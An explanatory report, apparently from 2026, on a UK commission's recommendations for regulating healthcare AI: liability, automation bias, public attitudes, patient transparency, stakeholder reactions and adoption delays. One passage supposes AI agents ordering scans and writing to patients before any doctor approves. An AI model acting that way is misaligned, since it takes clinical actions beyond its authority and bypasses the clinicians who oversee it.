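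In all four experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than advice from a good product would be, and no real patient was at risk. Results in actual care can be much better. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists supported by AI detected 29% more cancers than those using standard double reading.

A doctor and software can do well together even if the doctor rarely catches what the software misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of cancers and the software finds 95%. Out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologist alone misses 200 and the software 50. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark and still finds 80% of the cancers the software missed, ten go undetected. If seeing a clean result from the software lowers that 80% to 50%, 25 go undetected. Patients are still much better off than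 with the radiologist alone, but over-reliance has added 15 missed cancers, and the radiologist has signed the reports for all 25.

This weakens the case for treating the radiologist as the main safeguard. A hospital that shows the software's result first and allows little time for each X-ray should expect more misses, so it should share responsibility for them. Courts can already consider this by examining the trust's own conduct, but someone has to collect the evidence.

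### Could everyone blame someone else?

Before the Commission's second meeting, Ratnasuriya, one of its members, asked whether the developer, the deployer or the doctor is responsible when a system learns or adapts. Sharing responsibility could make that question harder to answer. In the woman's case, the company might blame the hospital's old machine, the hospital might blame the company for not warning it, and the radiologist might blame the software.

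The Commission says each group should have distinct duties, and that contracts should set out those of manufacturers and providers. Its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients had asked for "clear accountability if things go wrong" and that the recommendations deliver it, according to Healthcare Management.

Existing law already limits the problem for a patient seeking compensation, because the woman can sue the trust and leave it to argue with the company about who pays in the end. In an article on the call for evidence, the barrister Robert Kellar sets out a case for holding hospitals liable, because they choose the software, benefit from it and can insure against the risk. He also warns that open-ended liability could discourage them from adopting useful AI.

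Shared responsibility is riskier when the aim is to prevent the next missed cancer. If the company, the hospital and the MHRA can each see part of a problem, all three may wait for someone else to act. To prevent this, contracts could name one person at the hospital who must switch the AI reader off when misses reach an agreed number, and one at the company who must then investigate. Both would need enough time and authority to do this, which depends on NHS capacity as well as contract wording.

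## What the public wants and what patients would be told

The woman in Sheffield would have little reason to suspect the software unless someone told her the hospital had used it. According to the *Research Engagement Report*, participants at the Commission's liability roundtable noted that patients may not know when AI has influenced their care, which makes it harder to seek compensation. The last chapter of the Commission's report covers openness towards patients, drawing on polls and workshops about what people would accept from AI in the NHS.

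### What 78 people concluded

The most detailed research was a set of workshops that the research company Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026, with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 10 September, the day the Commission published its recommendations.

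The workshops were deliberative, meaning participants learned about the subject and discussed it before reaching a view. Experts briefed them, and they looked at real uses of healthcare AI and different ways of regulating it. Over three workshops, they considered what regulation should aim for, how to weigh accuracy against speed and equity, what makes regulation trustworthy, and which safeguards they would want.

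The project produced five principles for regulating healthcare AI. The MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report lists four of them:

- Accuracy matters most to the public.
- AI is acceptable only with human oversight.
- Riskier uses need stricter regulation.
- No group of patients should get worse care because of AI.

Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* adds that participants wanted continuous monitoring once AI is in use, clear accountability, and regulators who can step in when problems emerge. Participants would accept lighter rules for administrative software if someone still oversaw it.

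Participants generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. This is a demanding standard, because NHS clinicians often don't have enough time. Suppose a radiologist finds 90% of lung cancers on X-rays when unhurried, but 80% on a busy shift. A program that finds 85% would fall short of the participants' standard, even though it would do better than the busy radiologist. A regulator that applied the standard strictly could keep out software that would help patients now.

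Ipsos' summary describes the conclusions participants reached, but not how many of them changed their minds. If most wanted human oversight just as much at the end as at the start, better public information is unlikely to make people accept AI that works alone. If they became more relaxed as they learned more, the NHS might expect the public to become more accepting as AI becomes familiar.

The Commission's representatives helped design the research and could observe the in-person sessions. Their involvement made participants more likely to discuss choices the Commission faced, but it also gave the Commission some influence over which choices participants saw. All three workshop locations were in England and Wales, so the workshops are a weaker guide to opinion in Scotland and Northern Ireland, which run their own health services.

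### What the polls add

A workshop can show why people hold a view, but 78 people are too few to show how common it is. Even if Ipsos had picked them at random, a result of 50% could be out by 11 percentage points in either direction. The participants had also spent hours discussing AI with experts and each other, unlike most of the public.

Ipsos separately polled 2,214 UK adults in December 2025 from its KnowledgePanel, which has about 25,000 members recruited from randomly chosen addresses. The poll asked how acceptable various uses of AI in the NHS would be, with and without human oversight. Support was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for triage and prioritisation, meaning decisions about how urgently patients need care. Removing human oversight reduced support for every use, especially the riskier clinical ones. Over a quarter of respondents did not know where the NHS used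 AI.

The *Research Engagement Report* summarises these results without giving percentages or the wording of the questions. The wording could greatly affect answers about a term such as "human oversight", which one respondent might take to mean a doctor checking every result and another a manager looking at monthly totals.

More figures are available from the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), which covers the 2025 survey of 8,000 members of the public. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports these results for the public:

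| Question | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does technology make NHS care better or worse? | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Will AI make healthcare better or worse? | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| Would you use "Doctor in Your Pocket", a proposed AI feature, for non-urgent care? | 49% | 32% | 19% |

The questions are paraphrased, and the last column is the remainder after the other two. The 43% in the second row suggests that many people have not made up their minds about AI, so their experience of it in the next few years could change public opinion a lot.

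The larger survey may not be more accurate. With 8,000 people, chance would shift a result by only about one percentage point, compared with two for the Ipsos poll. But the 8,000 had signed up to an online survey panel, and people who do that may be more comfortable with technology than the rest of the population. The Health Foundation included extra people at risk of digital exclusion and weighted the results to match the census, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

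Women, people aged 16 to 24, and people with lower or less secure incomes tended to be less supportive of AI in healthcare. The result for young people is surprising, since they use AI more than most. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* surveyed 2,093 adults in March 2026. Among those aged 18 to 24, 88% said they had "personally used an AI chatbot", compared with 46% of those over 65. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but together they suggest that familiarity with AI does not by itself make people want it in their care.

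### Where the workshops and polls differ

The two methods agree on the main points, as the table shows.

| Subject | Ipsos poll | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative uses | The most acceptable | A clear benefit, and lighter rules would do |
| Diagnosis and other clinical decisions | Less acceptable, with triage at the bottom | Stricter rules |
| Human oversight | Its absence lowers support for every use | An important safeguard, especially for riskier uses |
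| How safe AI must be | Many said at least as safe as the best professionals, and a minority said it never would be | At least as good as the relevant clinician with enough time |
| Speed | Less important than safety and evidence | Useful for cutting waits, once accuracy and oversight are assured |

The poll and the workshops differ most on how safe AI must be. Many poll respondents compared AI with the best professionals, while workshop participants compared it with the clinician who would otherwise do the job. People who answer a poll in a few minutes may pick the highest standard because they give up nothing by doing so. Workshop participants had time to think about who would treat them without the AI.

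Polls may also underestimate how much people value speed. When a survey asks people to choose between safety and speed, speed can sound like a convenience, although a long wait for a diagnosis is also dangerous. The workshops are better evidence here, because participants discussed waiting times and still put accuracy and oversight first. People's behaviour can also differ from their stated priorities. In the King's College London poll, one in seven people had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. A quarter of those who turned to chatbots blamed long NHS waits, according to King's Health Partners (2026).

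For the Commission, the Health Foundation also reviewed UK research on public attitudes to AI in healthcare and found 32 relevant studies published since 2020. Most used hypothetical scenarios, and few looked at patients' experience of AI in practice. Someone's view of AI triage might change after it got them a quick appointment or sent them to the wrong clinic.

### People whom ordinary research may miss

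The MHRA commissioned the charity coalition National Voices to consult people who may be under-represented in standard public workshops. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* reports the views of young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. Each group met online for two hours to discuss software for note-taking, for triage and booking, and for diagnosis.

All three groups wanted information in plain language, a way to speak to a person, and the ability to opt out where needed. They also had concerns of their own:

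- Young people worried that a health service under pressure would use AI as a shortcut. They objected to undisclosed AI and were wary of private companies' involvement.
- People with a learning disability wanted firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions, and simple ways to give or refuse consent.
- Carers thought AI would miss emotional context. They feared a two-tier system in which people who could not use digital services got worse care.

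These groups were very small, with six people in the learning disability workshop. If one in ten people with a learning disability shared an objection, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six held it. The workshops can therefore show that a concern exists, but a lack of complaints about something is not evidence that people are happy with it.

Participants in these groups cared more about who would answer for harm than about technical explanations of how the AI worked, but respondents to the Ipsos poll put explainability among their top priorities for regulation, alongside safety and accountability. Explainability is easy to support on a list, but people discussing what to do when software makes a mistake may find an explanation of its answer less useful than knowing who will put things right.

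Patients' accounts show how AI can be introduced badly. Healthwatch England collects patients' views of health services in England. In its report *AI in NHS care* (2026), a blind person said that some chatbots do not work with screen-reading software. Another patient, who has learning difficulties and speech problems, wanted only to order a prescription but feared that the system "won't understand me like a real human". Patients like these may get no care at all unless they can reach a member of staff.

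### When a hospital would tell patients about AI

Robinson quotes the Commission's recommendation that healthcare organisations across the UK adopt a "proportionate, system-level approach to transparency" about AI in patient care. The MHRA describes this as a new "expectation to be informed". It meets a strong preference among respondents to the Health Foundation's survey to be told when AI is in use, especially where the risk is higher. People who sent questions to the Commission's public session in May also wanted clear communication more than technical detail.

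"Proportionate" implies that hospitals would not have to tell every patient about every use of AI. The MHRA's announcement gives no examples of uses they would or would not have to disclose, so the ones below are invented.

| Use of AI | What a proportionate approach might involve |
|---|---|
| Forecasting how many beds a ward will need | A general statement on the hospital's website |
| Marking suspicious areas on an X-ray that a radiologist also reads | A line in the appointment letter and the final report |
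| Drafting notes during a consultation | The GP mentions it at the start and can turn it off |
| Asking patients about symptoms and sorting them by urgency | A clear label before the first question, and a way to reach a person |
| Adjusting a drug dose before any clinician checks it | An explanation in advance and the patient's explicit agreement |

Risk alone would be a poor guide to what patients should be told. Note-taking software would rank low on a scale based on device law, since most of it is not a medical device, but patients have a practical reason to know about it. Healthwatch England began researching these products after patients told its local branches that the software was putting errors in medical records, as it explains in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The patient is often the only person besides the clinician who knows what was said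 in the consultation. A woman who knows that software drafted her referral letter may read it more carefully and notice that it lists her mother's diabetes as her own.

It would therefore make sense to consider what a patient could do with the information, as well as how dangerous the product is. The recommendation's wording allows this because it covers "AI-enabled products", not just medical devices.

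The approach also needs to be consistent everywhere. If one hospital gives patients a leaflet about AI and another tells them nothing, patients may wrongly conclude that the second doesn't use it. Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull (2026) asked for national consistency in its response to the call for evidence. The Commission's phrase "system-level" suggests something similar, though England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would each have to agree to it.

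### Looking up a device's safety record

The Commission wants the public to be able to search easily for safety information about a particular AI-enabled medical device, including adverse incidents. The MHRA would build on tools such as its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let anyone see the suspected side effects that patients and professionals have reported for a medicine. This would go further than the public register of AI devices that the Regulatory Horizons Council had proposed, since a register could list devices without including their adverse incidents.

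To use the search, a patient would have to know the name of the product. A letter that says only "we use AI to help read X-rays" would not be enough, because the hospital might have chosen any of several products. The two recommendations work together only if hospitals name the product, and preferably the version, somewhere the patient can find it. If the search covers only medical devices, it would also leave out exempt AI note-takers, so the patient with the wrong diagnosis in her letter would find nothing about the software that wrote it.

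The drug profiles also show how people could misread such a tool. A report records someone's suspicion and does not prove that the medicine caused the problem. The same would be true of an AI device, where a missed tumour might be due to the software, the scanner or the radiologist. A hospital with a good reporting culture could make a product look dangerous by reporting more. Each entry would need to include usage figures and state what the manufacturer's or the MHRA's investigation found and whether a later version has fixed the fault.

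Few patients can choose which software their hospital uses, so the searchable database may be most useful to hospital buyers, journalists, patients' charities and lawyers. HTN reports that the Commission separately recommended better communication about safety concerns, which could reach patients who would never think to search. A letter to everyone whose X-ray went through a faulty version of the software, for example, would help these patients more than a database.

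### Does being told bring a right to refuse?

In its announcement, the MHRA promises patients information but does not mention a right to refuse AI. An adult with the capacity to decide can already refuse an X-ray for any reason, including that AI software will read it. But patients generally cannot insist that the NHS provide care in a particular way. Unless the hospital offers an alternative, a patient told about the software can choose only between an X-ray read with AI and no X-ray.

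When software makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, data protection law requires the organisation to tell them about the decision, and to let them challenge it and ask for a person to intervene. These rules would not normally apply if a radiologist reads the X-ray and signs the report, although they might if the radiologist approved every result without looking. Equality law also requires the NHS to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a patient who can't use a triage chatbot because of a speech problem may be entitled to another route, whatever the policy on AI.

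A wider right to opt out would be popular. King's Health Partners lists it among the public's demands, and the National Voices groups wanted it too. How practical it is depends on what the software does. If 5% of patients at a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year asked for a reading without AI, and each reading took a radiologist two extra minutes, the hospital would need about 83 more hours of radiologists' time a year, which is affordable. The cost would be much higher if the hospital had cut radiologists' posts because of the software and had no one free to do the work.

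Opting out is harder when software decides which scans doctors look at first, because the patient's scan would still need a place in the queue. If the hospital put it in order of arrival, a dangerous bleed could wait behind 20 routine scans. Hospitals would have to explain this risk to the patient at the time, which is difficult in an emergency department.

Refusals could also weaken the monitoring that the Commission wants. If women or people on low incomes opted out more often, as their lower support in the survey suggests they might, hospitals would have fewer cases for judging how well the software works for these groups. This is more a reason to earn people's agreement and track who opts out than to deny them the choice.

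A sensible minimum would be a right to ask for a person wherever patients deal with AI directly, as with a chatbot or a note-taker, because an alternative usually exists and the patient is harmed most by a misunderstanding. For software in the background, it may be enough to tell patients and let them object, as in the L-plate stage, if a clinician still makes an independent decision.

### When AI is everywhere

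At a workshop that the Professional Standards Authority commissioned in February 2026, one contributor asked whether AI would soon be so common that people would expect it "somewhere through the process". ECG machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, are a precedent. They have printed a suggested interpretation for decades, and hospitals rarely mention this to patients.

Notices would lose some of their meaning if patients got one for every use of AI. A single hospital visit could soon involve AI that sorts the referral, books the appointment, drafts the notes, marks the X-ray and summarises the visit for the GP. A patient who got five similar-looking notices would probably agree to them all without reading, as many people do with cookie warnings on websites, and miss the one that mattered, perhaps about software whose results nobody checks.

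It is too early to rely on general awareness of AI in healthcare, since over a quarter of Ipsos' respondents did not know where the NHS used it. Awareness was also lower among older people and those on lower incomes, so assuming that everybody knows would fail these groups more than others. Even patients who expect AI to be involved in their care don't know which product cleared a particular X-ray.

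Hospitals could deal with this by separating notices from records. They could notify patients individually only about uses where the patient has a choice or can spot an error, and cover routine uses with general information. The patient's record could list the AI products used in each clinical decision, drawn from the version records that NHS Resolution already advises hospitals to keep. The woman in Sheffield would not have needed a long explanation before her X-ray, but with such a list, she and her lawyers would have known in November what to ask about.

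### A say in decisions

The Commission also recommended involving patients and the public. The MHRA's explainer, *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you*, promises them stronger opportunities to raise concerns and "have a say in how AI is used in healthcare". The National Voices groups wanted clinicians, regulators and the voluntary sector to share in governing AI.

Patients will have more say if they are consulted early. A hospital's patient panel that sees a triage chatbot before the hospital buys it can insist on a telephone line for people who can't use it, but if the panel first hears about the chatbot after the contract is signed, it can do little more than comment on the leaflet. A single event can also fall short of public demand. The Commission's public question session attracted 928 registrations, and people submitted 180 questions, but the speakers had an hour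 and could answer only some of the questions.

Collecting feedback routinely may achieve more than holding occasional events. Healthwatch Birmingham and Solihull argued that monitoring after sale should collect patients' experiences as well as safety incidents. For example, a booking system that keeps misunderstanding people with strong accents might cause no recorded harm, so the problem would not appear in incident reports. To find out about it, a hospital would have to contact the patients who gave up trying to book, because they would not be in the clinic to fill in a form.

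## How patient safety bodies, professions and researchers responded

Most organisations that commented on the Commission's report on 10 September 2026 welcomed it. The MHRA published supportive statements that day from four commissioners and nine outside organisations. One of the nine was the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, whose chair, Tim Mitchell, congratulated the Commission on "striking a good balance".

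### How independent were the welcomes?

At least five of the nine had contributed to the Commission's work, including the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR, 2026), which was "proud to have supported" it. The table lists the roles some launch-day responders had in that work.

| Responder | Part in the Commission's work |
|---|---|
| Health Foundation | Ran much of the research, and its chief executive was a commissioner |
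| Patient Safety Commissioner | Deputy chair |
| Health Research Authority | Worked closely with the Commission throughout, and has its chair as a non-executive director |
| Professional Standards Authority | Submitted evidence |
| Royal College of Radiologists | Submitted evidence and contributed to the work |
| Royal College of Pharmacy | Contributed principles that it later found in the recommendations |
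| ABHI, a trade association | Sat on the technology working group |

A college that had contributed for months would probably have welcomed the report even if it was merely acceptable, so its praise is weak evidence that the report was excellent. The Commission had also tested its draft recommendations with interested groups over the summer. Some critics may have won changes then and had less to complain about in September, which would have improved the report but also made a favourable response more likely.

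None of the nine was a patients' charity. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, had helped to lead the report, so she could hardly act as an outside critic of it. National Voices and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had also taken part in the work. A University of Cambridge commentary commended the Commission for rejecting a choice between regulation and innovation, but this praise has the same limitation because one of the commissioners, Neil Lawrence, is a Cambridge professor.

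Participants had reasons to be polite, so their reservations deserve more weight. Requests that organisations made before they knew what the Commission would recommend also deserve more weight.

### HSSIB's investigation of note-taking software

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has looked most closely at a single type of product. It investigates patient safety problems in England to find out how harm happens and how to prevent it, and does not assign blame or liability. The law bars it, with limited exceptions, from disclosing what people tell its investigators. A doctor who signed AI-drafted letters without reading them is therefore more likely to admit it to HSSIB than to a patient's lawyer. HSSIB can require a written reply to its recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them.

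HSSIB announced an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026). Eight days earlier, the MHRA had published its guidance leaving most note-taking software outside device law, but the investigation was not necessarily a reaction to it. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* attributes the investigation to concerns from national organisations and others, and to HSSIB's own review of the available information.

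That review found that hospitals were adopting the software increasingly quickly while its safety implications remained poorly understood. Published work had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB also saw signs that the processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was spotting new risks. If so, a low number of reported incidents would be poor evidence that the software is safe.

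The investigation covers adult patients in acute hospitals. HSSIB wants to know how the software has harmed or might harm patients, what other safety risks it creates, and how people understand accountability for it in hospitals and nationally. Investigators will use a framework that HSSIB developed for AI systems in general, so they could apply it to other products later.

Hospital findings may not transfer well to GP practices. A GP consultation usually has two speakers in a quiet room, while a ward round might have six, with another patient talking behind the next curtain, so the software could be more likely to attribute a symptom to the wrong person there. In general practice, the greater danger might be that a GP working alone has no colleague to notice a mistake.

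HSSIB can compare cases from different hospitals, which is especially useful for products whose makers have no duty under device law to investigate errors. Studying a few cases in depth shows how an omission reached a patient but doesn't show how often omissions occur. Regular audits are better for that, such as the monthly random samples that the supplier Accurx takes of notes from its own software. Auditors would also need the recording or transcript, because a note that omits a patient's weight loss can look complete.

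HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027. The government's roadmap for the 44 recommendations is due by spring, so officials will have to plan without HSSIB's findings or leave room to revise the plan. The MHRA is also due to consult in 2027 on which software counts as a device, and it could use the findings if that consultation is still open.

### Easy ways to raise concerns

HSSIB welcomed the Commission's focus on shared responsibility and on regulation throughout a product's life. Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, was particularly pleased with the proposal for guidance on human factors. The proposal fits HSSIB's purpose, since a better screen may do more to prevent mistakes than telling tired doctors to be more careful.

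Benneyworth also wanted patients and staff to have "easy routes to raise concerns and share their experiences". HSSIB sees this as a way for them to influence how AI is governed, which goes further than telling them when a hospital uses AI.

The current reporting routes are not easy to use. Suppose a nurse finds that AI software has invented an allergy in a discharge summary. If the software is a medical device, she can report the error through the Yellow Card scheme. If it is an exempt note-taker, she would probably use her hospital's own incident system, which feeds into a national NHS service for recording patient safety events. She is unlikely to know which kind of software wrote the summary, and a patient is even less likely to. With a single form that sent each report to the right organisation, neither would need to know.

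In its evidence to the Commission, the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) asked for developers, regulators and hospitals to exchange information continuously. It also asked how patients' experiences would be included in monitoring after sale. The Commission proposed better information sharing and more opportunities for patients to raise concerns, which cover much of this, but it did not specify who would have to reply to a patient.

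### Does the NHS have the capacity?

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, herself a commissioner, raised the most important reservation. She said the "real test" was whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely at the scale needed. In a second statement, which Healthcare Management reported, she called the recommendations an important step and said policymakers "now need to strengthen the infrastructure to harness AI's potential".

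By a rough calculation, checking AI products would take about 90 full-time clinicians across England's acute hospital trusts. This assumes that each of the roughly 120 trusts has 30 products and that checking one product takes a clinician four hours a month. Each trust would then need 120 hours a month, or about three-quarters of a full-time post. The total is a small share of the NHS workforce, but many of the products analyse scans, so much of the checking would fall to radiologists, and the RCR's census for 2024 estimated that the UK had 29% fewer of them than it needed.

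*Regulating AI in healthcare*, a BMJ Group article written before the Commission reported, similarly questioned whether regulatory capacity and infrastructure could keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to system-wide use. It also pointed out that a busy hospital cannot hold staffing levels and record-keeping constant, as a small trial's protocol may.

The RCR's president, Stephen Harden, wanted the government and the MHRA to act "without delay". He especially welcomed the support for monitoring AI in use, which he thought would give doctors the confidence to use it. Harden blamed gaps in regulation for holding back AI's potential in radiology, so he saw delay as harmful to patients.

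Acting quickly is compatible with Dixon's warning only if hospitals have the means to monitor AI before they are required to do so. Otherwise a trust might appoint a monitoring lead without giving that person time to do the job, then report every quarter that it has found no problems.

### What professionals need to know

Professional bodies mostly asked for clearer expectations. Bone (2026) reported in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* that the Commission itself had concluded that healthcare professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. The Royal College of Pharmacy wanted AI to support professional judgement, not replace it. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) had asked for a "stronger, clearer and more coherent" regulatory system.

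Several regulators would have to provide that clarity. The Professional Standards Authority (2026) audits the ten professional regulators and reviews their decisions about individual practitioners, but does not itself set the detailed rules for doctors or nurses. After the Commission reported, the Authority's chair, Caroline Corby, promised to build on the coordination it had already begun among the regulators.

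Coordination between regulators matters because different professions use the same software. A doctor and a radiographer at one hospital might both report X-rays with the Leeds company's reader, although they answer to different regulators. If one regulator expected a written reason for every disagreement with the software and the other did not, the hospital would have two rules for the same task.

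The Health Research Authority had asked for clarity about when AI work counts as research. The usual test is whether a project aims to produce new knowledge that applies elsewhere. A hospital that measures the X-ray reader's accuracy to decide whether to keep it is probably evaluating its own service. If 20 hospitals pooled their results to learn where the reader works badly, the project would look more like research, which can require ethical review. It could therefore be unclear whether the monitoring that the Commission wants counts as research.

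The HRA says some of the Commission's recommendations recognise its role in helping organisations understand these requirements. It will consider them alongside a new two-year plan, which includes a promise of clearer guidance. Routine safety monitoring would be a good early example, because hospitals may delay it if they fear they need research approval.

### Shared or separate accountability?

Das-Gupta and Begley, who had criticised the summary of the call for evidence in July, wanted accountability to be "explicit" and "non-overlapping" so that no safety task falls between two organisations. This demand is stricter than shared responsibility, although the Commission also wants each group to have distinct duties.

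Their principle works better for fixing faults, where one named person needs the duty to act, than for finding them. If the company and the hospital both count missed cancers, one may notice a problem the other overlooks, so overlap makes patients safer.

Medical Protection's complaint about product liability was the clearest criticism of the final report. It argues that developers would have a stronger reason to design their software safely if they had to pay for more of the harm it causes. It also thinks clinicians should have the same clarity about faulty AI as about faulty physical equipment.

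Medical Protection was disappointed even though it had known for months that the Law Commission was reviewing product liability. It had mentioned the review in a June 2026 statement. A recommendation from the National Commission would have added a health body's view to a review that covers all kinds of products, but it would not have changed the law any sooner.

Patient Safety Learning had made a more modest request, that the Department of Health and Social Care and the MHRA bring together NHS Resolution, professional regulators and the Care Quality Commission to clarify where liability lies. The Commission did recommend that the department bring health organisations together, but the aim was to make sure patients have access to redress. That leaves the charity's question about who should be liable largely unanswered.

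### AI outside device law and cyberattacks

Patient Safety Learning also asked who regulates AI that affects patients but does not meet the definition of a medical device. Neither the Commission's clearer definition nor its readiness toolbox would make a single regulator responsible for an AI note-taking tool that falls outside that definition.

The Professional Record Standards Body, which develops standards for patients' records, put data quality first in its evidence. Exempt software can affect data quality. If a note-taker records a mother's diabetes as her daughter's, a certified program that later reads the daughter's record may calculate her risk of heart disease from the wrong history. Checks on the certified program before sale would not catch this error, because its calculation would be correct for the data it received.

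Cybersecurity was another of the charity's priorities, but the MHRA's announcement of the recommendations does not mention it. In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. One of the affected trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on a widely used AI product could similarly disrupt many hospitals at once, and testing the product's accuracy would not reveal that risk.

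### Do the tools save enough time?

The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had "deep concerns" about the research behind the claimed benefits of current AI tools. It told the Commission that this issue needed a high-level strategic assessment and was outside the scope of regulation. On that view, the NHS could still spend money on software that helps very little even if the Commission did its job well.

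Benefits are hard to separate from safety, though, because both depend on how carefully people check the software's output. Suppose a GP sees 30 patients a day and spends three minutes writing notes for each. If software drafts the notes and the GP glances at each draft for one minute, the GP saves an hour a day. If a proper check takes two and a half minutes, the saving falls to 15 minutes.

A supplier could therefore measure the time saved by GPs who barely check the drafts, and the error rate among GPs who check them thoroughly. Both figures could be accurate, but no practice would get both benefits at once. NHS buyers could ask suppliers to measure both for the same clinicians over the same period.

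### Recommendations to "consider"

In *Is regulating AI in the NHS the right decision?*, McDonald (2026) supported regulation throughout a product's life and called the report a credible beginning. Joe McDonald is a former NHS psychiatrist who now sits on an advisory board of The Access Group, a software supplier. His main doubt was about speed, because companies can revise language models faster than NHS boards make decisions.

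McDonald also noticed, without giving a count, that a fair number of the 44 recommendations ask the MHRA or the department only to "consider" an action. An agency could carry out such a recommendation in full by studying the idea for a year and rejecting it. The wording is still reasonable where the evidence is thin, and an advisory body can't settle every detail of a new law. Hospitals need a firm commitment to better warnings about faulty software, but a proposal as untested as a new route to market may benefit from a year of study.

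## Whether regulation slows or speeds the use of AI in the NHS

McDonald blamed slow NHS boards for part of the difficulty in using AI well. When ministers launched the Commission in September 2025, they instead blamed regulatory uncertainty for holding back useful products, especially software that drafts notes, according to *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. Others involved in the Commission's work argue that good regulation helps AI to spread, while some respondents to the call for evidence feared that hurrying would put patients at risk.

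### What the trade associations want

The trade associations complain more about unpredictable and repetitive checks than about strict ones. In statements the MHRA published with the Commission's report, ABHI welcomed a "proportionate, predictable" approach, and the BioIndustry Association wanted "clear, safe and predictable routes to market". Both wanted the clarity to extend to adoption, when hospitals choose, buy and install a product.

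techUK was more specific. It complained of "duplicative assurance and procurement burdens across the NHS" and proposed that once one part of the NHS has assessed a product, the rest should reuse the result. Suppose the Leeds company offers its X-ray reader to 40 trusts, and each sends a safety questionnaire that takes two days to complete. The company would spend 80 working days giving mostly the same answers.

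Denniston wrote in November 2025 that many of the companies building these products are too small to survive long delays, and that the NHS and its patients also lose out when one closes.

Trade associations are not neutral, because their members profit from faster sales whether or not the products help patients. According to the Commission's *Research Engagement Report*, companies at the techUK roundtable wanted clearer guidance on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins, rather than a change in the law. Guidance would be quicker, but they may also prefer it because a new law could expose them to more claims. Their complaint about duplication is easier to accept, because hospital staff have to read all the questionnaires.

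### Regulation as a source of trust

The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy" in its essay on the Commission's report. Neil Lawrence, one of the commissioners, chairs the programme. ai@cam argues that much of the innovation people hope for requires trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. It also argues that people will trust AI if it improves their care, has safeguards they understand and comes with a clear route to redress, and that publicity campaigns won't persuade them it is safe.

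The essay also argues that a hospital has to know whether its own staff are using a model safely for a particular purpose, not just whether the model is safe. AI agents make this harder because they take actions as well as give answers. An agent might order a follow-up scan, book it and write to the patient before any doctor has decided that the scan is necessary. The essay calls the result "agentic debt", meaning that the hospital saves time now but later has to work out where a doctor's judgement should come in.

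Several suppliers also presented oversight as good for business. Clare Fripp of Philips said that evidence from real use can reveal risks, improve products and build confidence in wider adoption. According to Healthcare Management, Accurx said its monthly checks of AI-drafted notes meet the standard the Commission is calling for. Some companies have little to lose by supporting oversight. Philips can afford to collect evidence that a company with six employees could not, and Accurx's note-taker may be exempt from the device rules that the Commission wants to tighten.

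### The case against hurrying

The most direct objections to speed appear in the call for evidence, where the MHRA quotes respondents without naming them. A medical royal college wrote that speed "cannot be prioritised over safety". A patient or member of the public objected to "the race to be seen as the first".

The Commission's aims gave some grounds for concern about safety. Its mission included "a globally competitive regulatory environment that attracts investment", according to the MHRA's page on the recommendations. The MHRA's *Summary minutes first meeting of National Commission* mention an ambition for Great Britain to be the "fastest and safest place" to regulate medical AI. Speed and safety are often compatible, since clear rules save time without lowering the standard, but they conflict when another six months of testing would reveal a fault.

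In such a conflict, most of the pressure on a regulator favours speed. A company knows how long it has waited for approval and can complain to a minister, whereas a patient whose tumour the software missed may never find out. Relaxing a rule is also usually cheaper and quicker than building a monitoring system. Hospitals could therefore get new products years before anyone can track how well they work, even if each recommendation is sensible on its own.

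The Commission can reply that it also proposed closer monitoring and fines, which a plan designed only for speed would have left out. But these measures protect patients only once they are in place, so the critics' case depends largely on the order in which the changes take effect.

### What delayed chest AI in English hospitals

The NHS's AI Diagnostic Fund offers some evidence on what takes time when hospitals adopt AI. NHS England launched the fund in July 2023, providing £21 million for 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts to use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, which chose the products. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, examined ten of the networks between March and September 2024. It draws on 51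 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

NHS England expected the networks to agree contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the software in December. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed their contracts about four, six and ten months late. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, the software was running in 43 of the 66 trusts.

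Waiting for device approval doesn't explain this delay, because suppliers had to show that they met the MHRA's requirements before they could bid. There was no shortage of approved products either, since sixteen suppliers bid and only two won contracts in the ten networks. The table shows what took time, with a judgement in the last column on whether changing device law would help.

| Cause of delay | What happened | Would changing device law help? |
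|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Panels compared between four and nine bids, and some members felt overwhelmed by technical documents | A little, if suppliers had to provide a short standard summary |
| Contracts | Losing suppliers disputed decisions, and most networks could not sign on behalf of their trusts | No |
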